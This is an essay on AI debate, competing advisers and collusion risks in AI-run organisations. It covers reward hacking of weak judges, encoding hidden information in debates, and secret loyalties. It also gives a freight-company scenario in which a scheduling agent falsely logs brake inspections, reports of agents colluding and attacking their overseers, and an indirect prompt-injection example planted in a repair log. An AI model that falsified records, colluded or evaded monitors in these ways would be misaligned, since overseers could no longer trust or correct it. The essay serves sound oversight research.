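| Result for AI judges | Some gained, some lost | Gains in three pairings, none in two |

The second and third rows probably matter most. If a critic says that a program fails when the input is zero, the judge can work through the program with zero. If two debaters disagree about American policy in the 1970s, a judge who can't look up the answer either remembers it or goes by which side sounds more plausible. An objection is also evidence in itself when the critic is free to agree, whereas an assigned opponent would object to anything.

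So there is little conflict. Carro and colleagues see their results as consistent with the two pairings that did not improve, in which the critic had no advantage over the judge. Elasky and colleagues are more cautious, because they had only five pairings and doubt that their explanation applies straightforwardly to debates with assigned positions.

It is still unclear why people gained when many AI judges did not. Part of the reason is that the AI judges could often answer correctly before the debate. But when the researchers instructed AI judges to hold particular beliefs, half of them false, so that their accuracy started near 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by ten points and Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. The choice of judge seems to matter as much as the procedure.

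### Training with a critic, and a cooperative alternative

An AI system rewarded for pleasing a weaker judge may learn to fool the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, showed this happening with competition-style mathematics problems. As training went on, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. When the system also had to face a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% from training directly on the known answers.

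The critic also learned to cheat. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing longer and longer objections, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit its objections to 150 words. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it, but acknowledge that a word limit can also prevent a good critic from explaining a subtle point.

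Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested cooperation instead of competition in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They took pairs of AI advisers that had given different answers to expert-level questions and told them to work out together exactly where they disagreed. Either adviser could change its answer. Weak AI judges that read these discussions were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

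This works only if the advisers are honest, as the researchers assume. Two advisers who want to mislead a board could stage a disagreement and then agree on the wrong answer. But the result does suggest that a contest wastes some of what honest advisers know, because a debater who realises the other side is right has to keep arguing.

### Rhetoric and the volume of claims

A debater can also win by means unrelated to the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured this using AI-generated debates about short detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the 68 debates, one side also used a technique aimed at a known weakness in human judgement: extra length, professional jargon, logical fallacies, or repeated use of information introduced early on.

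The 369 judges shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used the technique, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points. The techniques helped both honest and dishonest debaters. None of the four had a statistically significant effect alone, because too few judges saw each one. The researchers also kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one of six AI models, so the figure measures the effect of rhetoric already selected for being persuasive. The test is still fair, because training a debater to win would also select for persuasive rhetoric.

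AI systems are already unusually good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Before and after each conversation about a British policy question, people rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI systems were compared with human persuaders who included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, but the AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than they did. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised their donations more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

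The AI system's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human debater's length and typing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters were after extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which speakers had been inaccurate.

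These conversations had no opposing debater, so they resemble consultancy more than debate, and an opponent might have caught some of the false claims. They do suggest that a human critic would be at a disadvantage against an AI adviser that can write without limit. The effects mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but a board that votes the same afternoon would decide before they faded.

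Word limits are the obvious remedy, and they may sacrifice little, since the critic's first message produced most of the effect in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. A board could ask each side for one page and take a day to check the important claims.

### Why honest debaters may not be enough

Holland, Zhu and Xue argued in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) that debaters could still pursue aims of their own even if they made only true statements and the judge always reached the right verdict. There is usually more than one honest way to win an argument, because a debater can choose which true claims to make, how to put them and in what order.

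In the block of flats, the question might be whether the roof needs replacing. It does, and an adviser can win the debate honestly with photographs of either rotten beams or gutters that the caretaker failed to clear. If the owners see the gutters, they may also want to dismiss the caretaker, though nobody asked them about that and they have heard only one side of it.

Holland and colleagues analyze how small errors can carry hidden information in a form of debate where one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any that is too far off. If a challenge succeeds only against errors of more than 0.02, a debater can safely report 0.51 instead of 0.50. One such report gives the judge almost no information, but the hidden information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so a long debate can convey a lot. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have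 the opponent look for small errors that persist over many rounds.

They measured how much hidden information the transcript contains, but did not test whether it changes anyone's mind. More generally, an opponent has a reason to expose a slant only if the slant hurts the opponent. Krishna and Morgan's result about opposed advisers has the same limit, since two advisers who disagree about the roof may both want the caretaker gone.

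### How a board's task differs

Companies do not seem to rely on debate yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar method of oversight in production. The evidence therefore comes from experiments, whose tasks were easier than a board's work in several ways.

All of these experiments except the persuasion study used questions with known answers. This let Kenton and colleagues see that their judge was becoming unreliable, and let Liu and colleagues distinguish successful lies from successful true claims. A board that asks whether to close a factory may never learn what would have happened otherwise, so its minutes would not show whether its advisers were gradually becoming better at winning arguments than at being right.

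Carro's judges also read only about 600 words, and someone else had chosen the question. Directors face thousands of documents, and much depends on what reaches the agenda.

Both debaters usually had the same access to the facts, too. In the detective stories, both sides worked from the same text and were told not to invent evidence. Inside a company, the AI system that runs operations may hold the logs while a rival adviser sees only what the company hands over. That adviser can point out that an explanation sounds odd but can't produce the record that disproves it. Elasky's results suggest that this limited access would remove most of the benefit, because the critic has to know something the judge doesn't.

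Finally, the judges had little personal stake in the outcome. Liu's participants earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit and had never met the suspects. Directors, by contrast, may have hired the chief executive whose plan is under attack, or voted for an earlier version of the plan. Irving and colleagues worried from the start that people might reject any argument against what they already believed. Carro's judges did change their minds, but the topic was supersonic aircraft and they did not have to explain the change to shareholders.

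## Proposals for competing AI advisers to those who oversee AI-run organisations

A debate settles one question that somebody has already chosen. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, has proposed broader rules that cover which AI systems draw up an organisation's plans, which carry them out, and which tell the humans how the work is going. He set out the reasoning in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and reprinted the part about collusion in a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Drexler says the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish the idea.

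### Drexler's division of labour

Many people worry that a very capable AI system could pursue aims of its own and that nobody could stop it. Drexler replies that nobody has to put so much ability into one system. He would split a large undertaking into four jobs:

1. Several AI systems compete to propose plans and criticise one another's.
2. Humans choose a plan, advised by AI systems that compete to find problems and explain the options.
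3. Specialised AI agents carry out the plan in small steps and compete to deliver on time and within budget.
4. Other AI systems monitor spending, progress and compliance with the law, and report to the humans, who can change the plan.

Large human organisations already work roughly like this, even though not every employee is trustworthy. The AI systems might all cooperate against the humans, but Drexler argues that collusion needs favourable conditions and that designers control most of them. He also thinks designers would often choose conditions unfavourable to collusion for ordinary practical reasons.

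| Collusion is easier when | It is harder when | Practical reason to choose the harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems need to take part | Many do | More proposals give better answers |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Any critic can expose a bad answer |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They differ | Critics do better work when their aims are opposed |
| Any system can contact any other | Messages pass through a few channels | Faults spread less easily |
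| They deal with each other repeatedly and see the results | Each decision stands alone | A fixed model without memory gives steadier results |
| They all know these facts | Each knows little about the others | A system needs only the information for its own task |

The argument is most convincing for AI systems that only answer questions, which that part of the 2019 report covers. Companies now want agents that remember last month's work, read each other's files and learn how the business runs. Each feature makes an agent more useful but also moves the organisation towards the left-hand column. Drexler reasons from elementary game theory and offers no experiments, so it is unclear how many of the conditions in the right-hand column a designer would need.

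### A freight company with two advisers

Suppose a freight company has 900 lorries and almost no office staff. AI systems plan the routes, set prices, book repairs and keep the records. Five human directors meet every four weeks. Each lorry needs a brake inspection every eight weeks, so about 450 inspections fall due between meetings.

The company's AI proposes to inspect the brakes every twelve weeks instead. Its log lists 450 inspections in the last four weeks, which found only four serious faults. The directors send the proposal to two AI advisers from different makers, neither of which made the company's own AI. Both advisers read the log, check the calculations and recommend approval.

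In fact the garages carried out only 310 inspections. The agent that schedules the lorries scores well when deliveries arrive on time, and it sometimes marked a busy lorry's inspection as done instead of sending the lorry to the garage. The records showed no faults for the 140 missing inspections, which made the brakes look safer than they were. Neither adviser reasoned badly, but both relied on the same records, the weakness that Alexander George saw in advice to presidents.

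If the garages sent copies of their invoices straight to the advisers, either one could see that 140 were missing, whereas adding a third adviser to read the same log would not help. A director could also pick ten inspections from the log at random and telephone the garages. Since 31% of the entries are false, the chance that all ten would be genuine is only about 2%.

The table applies the six questions to this arrangement. An AI adviser has no office head who can be dismissed, so the second question becomes who picks the model and can switch it off.

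| Question | As first set up | What the board could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| What can it see? | The company's log | A log whose past entries the company cannot alter, and records sent directly by garages, insurers and fuel suppliers |
| Who appoints and removes it? | The chief executive chose both makers | The board chooses, for a fixed term |
| Who pays? | The company's purchasing system, which its AI runs | The board, from a budget set a year ahead |
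| Who decides what it publishes? | The company's AI condenses both reports into two pages | Each director receives both reports in full |
| Has it the skill? | Good at accounts, untested on brakes | Tests on past cases, and a mechanic the board can call |
| Does the principal use it? | Directors approve if both advisers agree | Directors must answer serious warnings in writing |

The first row matters most and is the hardest to maintain. The company could have good reasons for moving its repair records to a new system that the advisers can't read. A change in the source of student income data similarly left CBO with less information.

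### How much the second adviser adds

Now suppose the records are complete, and each adviser misses a real problem with probability p. Let r be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one adviser's misses tell us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same problems. The probability that both miss a problem is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the probability for two unrelated advisers. The second is the covariance of the two advisers' errors, which measures how much they tend to fail together. It equals r times p(1 − p), the variance of an event that happens with probability p.

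If two advisers each miss 10% of problems, the share missed by both is 1% when their errors are independent, but 6.4% when their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The next table applies these rates to 100 real problems, of which the first adviser misses ten.

| Correlation of errors | Both advisers miss | Of the first adviser's ten misses, the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0 |
| 0.07 | 1.6% | 8.4 |
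| 0.42 | 4.8% | 5.2 |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.60 | 6.4% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 |

The values between 0 and 1 come from recent measurements. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models judge which of two responses was better, using pairs with a trusted answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different makers, were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and 0.60 on a second set of questions about safety.

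Buying models from different makers did little to reduce the correlation between them. When Hossain and colleagues added three of Google's Gemini models to the comparison, leading models from different makers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small model with downloadable weights was only 0.07.

Older studies found the same pattern with other measures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. This figure is not r, because it excludes questions that either model got right. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different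 makers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adjusted for accuracy and also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

Nobody has established why the models' errors are correlated. It may be because makers train on much of the same text, or because some questions mislead any capable reader. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, which hardly changed the result, but they measured difficulty by how well the small models did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge, so a board can't count on avoiding shared errors by buying a different type of product.

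### Why a vote wastes the disagreement

Adding advisers helps less than a board might expect. If k advisers have errors with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on short questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

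When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But a board's questions are often ambiguous too, and directors would be tempted to treat a unanimous answer as proof.

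In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among fifteen models often overruled a correct answer. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses, because fifteen models choosing among a few options will cover most of the options.

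A board should therefore treat an adviser's objection as a reason to investigate, however many other advisers disagree. But if directors investigate every lone objection, they will soon be investigating constantly and will start to ignore objections. To avoid this, they could ask the objector for one fact that someone could check by the next day. Objections of this kind also helped AI judges in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

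Given the small models' low correlation, one of them might serve as a cheaper second adviser. When the advisers miss problems at different rates, p₁ and p₂, the probability that both miss a problem is p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). Suppose the first adviser misses 10% of problems and a small model misses 34%, roughly its error rate in the experiment. With a correlation of 0.07, they both miss the same 4.4% of problems. Two leading models that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.42, both miss the same 4.8%. The small model therefore protects the board slightly better than a second leading model would, because its errors are less correlated with the first adviser's.

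That calculation makes the small model look better than it is. The model would also raise many more false alarms, and its errors in choosing between two responses may not resemble its errors in reading a freight company's accounts. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a majority vote of the three leading models still gave more accurate final verdicts than a mixed panel of eleven, with 93.3% of pairs right compared with 91.5%.

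Directors can estimate r, the correlation between their advisers' errors, by giving the advisers old cases with known answers, disguised as live ones. If two advisers each miss about ten problems in a hundred, they will both miss about one of the same problems if their errors are unrelated, and about six if r is 0.6. A hundred cases give only a rough estimate, but it is enough to distinguish between these two levels of correlation.

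Missing records can undo these gains. Suppose the company's AI leaves 5% of problems out of the log entirely and the two advisers' errors are otherwise unrelated. Both will miss that 5%, plus 1% of the rest, for a total of about 6%. A correlation of 0.56 between their errors would have the same effect, and changing the advisers would not improve the result.

### Agreement by arrangement

Collusion looks the same to the directors as a shared mistake, because in both cases two advisers report that the brakes are fine, but colluding advisers know they are not. The theory of collusion suggests looking for whoever would gain from the advisers' silence, which in the freight company is the scheduling agent. It is less obvious what the agent could offer an adviser, which has no use for a bribe or a later job. One possibility is a good rating, if the board asks the company's AI how useful each adviser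 has been.

AI systems can also favour one another without agreeing to. Goel and colleagues found that models marking other models' answers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a more accurate Llama model. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges particularly overrated weaker models from their own maker. The board therefore has good reason not to hire an adviser from the company that made its operating AI.

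By Drexler's conditions, the freight company is protected against collusion in some ways and exposed in others. Only three parties would have to cooperate, which makes collusion easier. But if each adviser can write directly to the directors, one honest adviser is enough to ruin the plan. The greatest weakness is that the advisers and the company's AI could communicate through the company's files if both advisers can write notes in them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text, among the ways AI systems might collude. The board could give the advisers read-only copies of the records and keep each from seeing the other's report until both have finished.

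Whether an adviser should keep its memory is a harder choice, because one that starts afresh every four weeks cannot build up a tacit agreement with the company's AI, but also cannot notice that repair costs have risen slowly for a year. The directors could give each new copy the past reports they think it needs. If they choose the right ones, this removes most of the history the two AIs might use to collude and still shows the trend in repair costs.

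Two copies of one model may be able to coordinate without communicating, since each can predict what the other is likely to do by considering what it would do itself. This is another reason to use advisers from different makers, even if doing so barely reduces shared mistakes.

There is little evidence on actual collusion, but what exists is not reassuring. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #79* how the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face cooperated covertly. Those agents came from one maker and were working on the same kind of task, so the case shows little about rivals hired to criticise each other, but it does suggest that restricting communication is harder than Drexler's table implies. Hammond and colleagues include a case study in which AI agents attacked the agents overseeing them without being prompted to, and they list collusion as an open problem for safety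 schemes that rely on adversaries. Drexler's conclusion that such collusion "can readily be avoided" goes well beyond what anyone has tested.

### What the adviser's maker wants

The makers of the two advisers would probably each like to replace the maker of the company's operating AI, whose contract is worth far more than an advisory one. Both therefore gain if the directors lose confidence in the current system, so they are biased in the same direction, like the management company and the contractor in the roof example. The directors can counter this bias by letting the company's AI answer each criticism, because its maker has the opposite interest. If one of the advisers' makers also sells the company warehouse software, it has a reason to keep quiet about problems instead, and the directors need to know that before they read its report.

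An adviser's maker can also change the model, raise the price or withdraw the service, and depending on the contract it may see what the directors ask. Suppose the maker updates the model in March and the number of warnings falls by half. The company may have improved, or the new model may be more lenient. The directors could find out by running both versions on the same records for a few months, but only if their contract keeps the old version available.

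A deeper worry is that someone could build a hidden bias into the model. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar call this a secret loyalty in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power. An adviser with a secret loyalty could be accurate on almost everything and mislead the board only on matters important to whoever planted the loyalty. Directors would not find it by reading the adviser's reports, and tests on old cases would miss it unless one of the cases involved the hidden interest. Using advisers from two makers does help here, because somebody would have to corrupt both models in the same direction.

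The board could also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. The maker could then neither see the board's questions nor alter the model, although any loyalty trained into it beforehand would remain.

### Differences between makers

Some makers' models cheat far more often than others'. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security start-up Gray Swan, includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using, and finished without reporting it. An agent that ticks off a brake inspection to keep a lorry moving fails in a similar way.

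| Model | Maker | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Two of Google's models are nearly 55 points apart, so a board should look up the particular model rather than rely on the maker's name. Small differences near the top mean little, because the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test also covers agents doing tasks, so it is better evidence of which model should run the lorries than of which would advise the board honestly.

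An adviser also needs to resist instructions planted in the documents it reads from the overseen body, which the cheating test doesn't measure. Somebody could, for example, add a line to a repair log telling any AI reader to report no concerns. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The ranking changes on Gray Swan's test of it. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. No maker came out best on everything, which is a modest argument for having advisers from two makers.

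Gray Swan is itself an information channel, and it has a conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. However, it funds its public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts.

### Advisers as good as the company's own AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar separately recommend that those who oversee a powerful organisation should have AI as capable as the AI of those they oversee. They worry that a few people with exclusive access to the best systems could outmanoeuvre everyone meant to restrain them, including legislatures and courts. The debate experiments give some indirect support, since a critic helped only when it knew something the judge did not.

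The freight company's directors can meet this standard fairly easily by buying a model as good as the one that runs the lorries. They may still buy too little of its time. If the company has thousands of agents working all day and the board pays for a few hours of advice a month, even a very capable adviser will review only a small part of what happened. A board could fix its advisers' computing budget as a share of the company's, so that the two grow together.

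The board of an AI company has a much worse problem, because the company's staff may use an internal model that nobody outside can buy. The only equally capable adviser would then belong to the company that the board oversees. The managers trained that model, and it may share the errors, and perhaps the aims, of the systems it reports on, but any other adviser the board uses may be too weak to follow the work.

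A partial solution is to have the strong internal model search for problems and an outside model check what it finds, because checking that a particular monitor was off for a week takes less ability than discovering it. This guards against false alarms but not against problems that the internal model finds and does not report, so the outside model also has to do some searching, even if it does it less well. Embedded evaluators could help by controlling the copy of the internal model that the board uses, which would at least stop managers from giving it different instructions.

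### One adviser without aims of its own

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern AI, would use an AI with no interests of its own instead of competing advisers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world and takes no actions. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. A second part answers questions by weighing those theories, and gives probabilities instead of flat statements. They also suggest using it as a guard on other AI systems. It would estimate the chance that an agent's planned action causes harm, and the agent could go ahead only if the chance was low enough.

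Such a system would treat the freight company's log as something to explain, and not simply as true. Suppose that, before seeing any invoices, it puts the chance of false inspection entries at 5%. It then learns that the garages billed for about a third fewer inspections than the log lists. If the log were false, a gap like that would be 80% likely. If the log were accurate, late billing might produce the gap 2% of the time. The chance that the log is false is now

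(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 68%

A director can use that answer because it shows that something is probably wrong, that the adviser isn't certain, and that a few calls to the garages would be worthwhile.

The measured correlations strengthen the case for this proposal. If two leading advisers share most of their mistakes, a board gives up less by relying on one, and an adviser without aims has no reason to exaggerate or collude. But it also has no reason to look for problems unprompted, whereas Tirole's advocates search because they want to win. Someone would have to ask it whether the inspections took place, and the freight company's directors did not know there was anything to ask. Because an AI system does not get bored or save itself effort, the directors could tell a Scientist AI to test every claim in the log against outside records. This would partly meet the objection,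 as long as they obtained those records.

It would be hard to verify that a system has no aims. Bengio and colleagues offer a plan for building one, but a board that bought the result would be trusting its maker's account of the training. Drexler's approach requires less trust in any single system and more in the arrangement around it. The two ideas are also easy to combine, since the question-answering systems in Drexler's 2019 argument are meant to have little agency, and a board could use one Scientist AI and one ordinary critic.

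### Who has to check

Adding AI systems to an organisation can also make each of them less careful. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents could get more done than a single agent but behave worse, even though each agent had been safety-trained. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else when several people could deal with it. Psychologists have studied this in human bystanders since the 1960s. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less than single agents and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

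Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the whole team. Letting the agents talk in a group or criticise each other's work did not reliably help. The result on criticism is a difficulty for Drexler, who relies heavily on AI systems criticising each other. However, the AI critics he proposes would have opposed aims, while the agents in this study shared a goal. The result therefore applies more directly to the systems that carry out plans in his scheme than to the rival systems that advise the humans.

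In the freight company, the agent that paid the garages had the invoices and the agent that wrote the safety summary had the log. Either could have compared the two records, but each could assume that the other had done so. The board's advisers could make the same assumption if the directors tell both to look for anything wrong. The directors could instead make one adviser responsible for brakes and the other for the accounts, have each spot-check the other's area, and name one director to telephone the garages.
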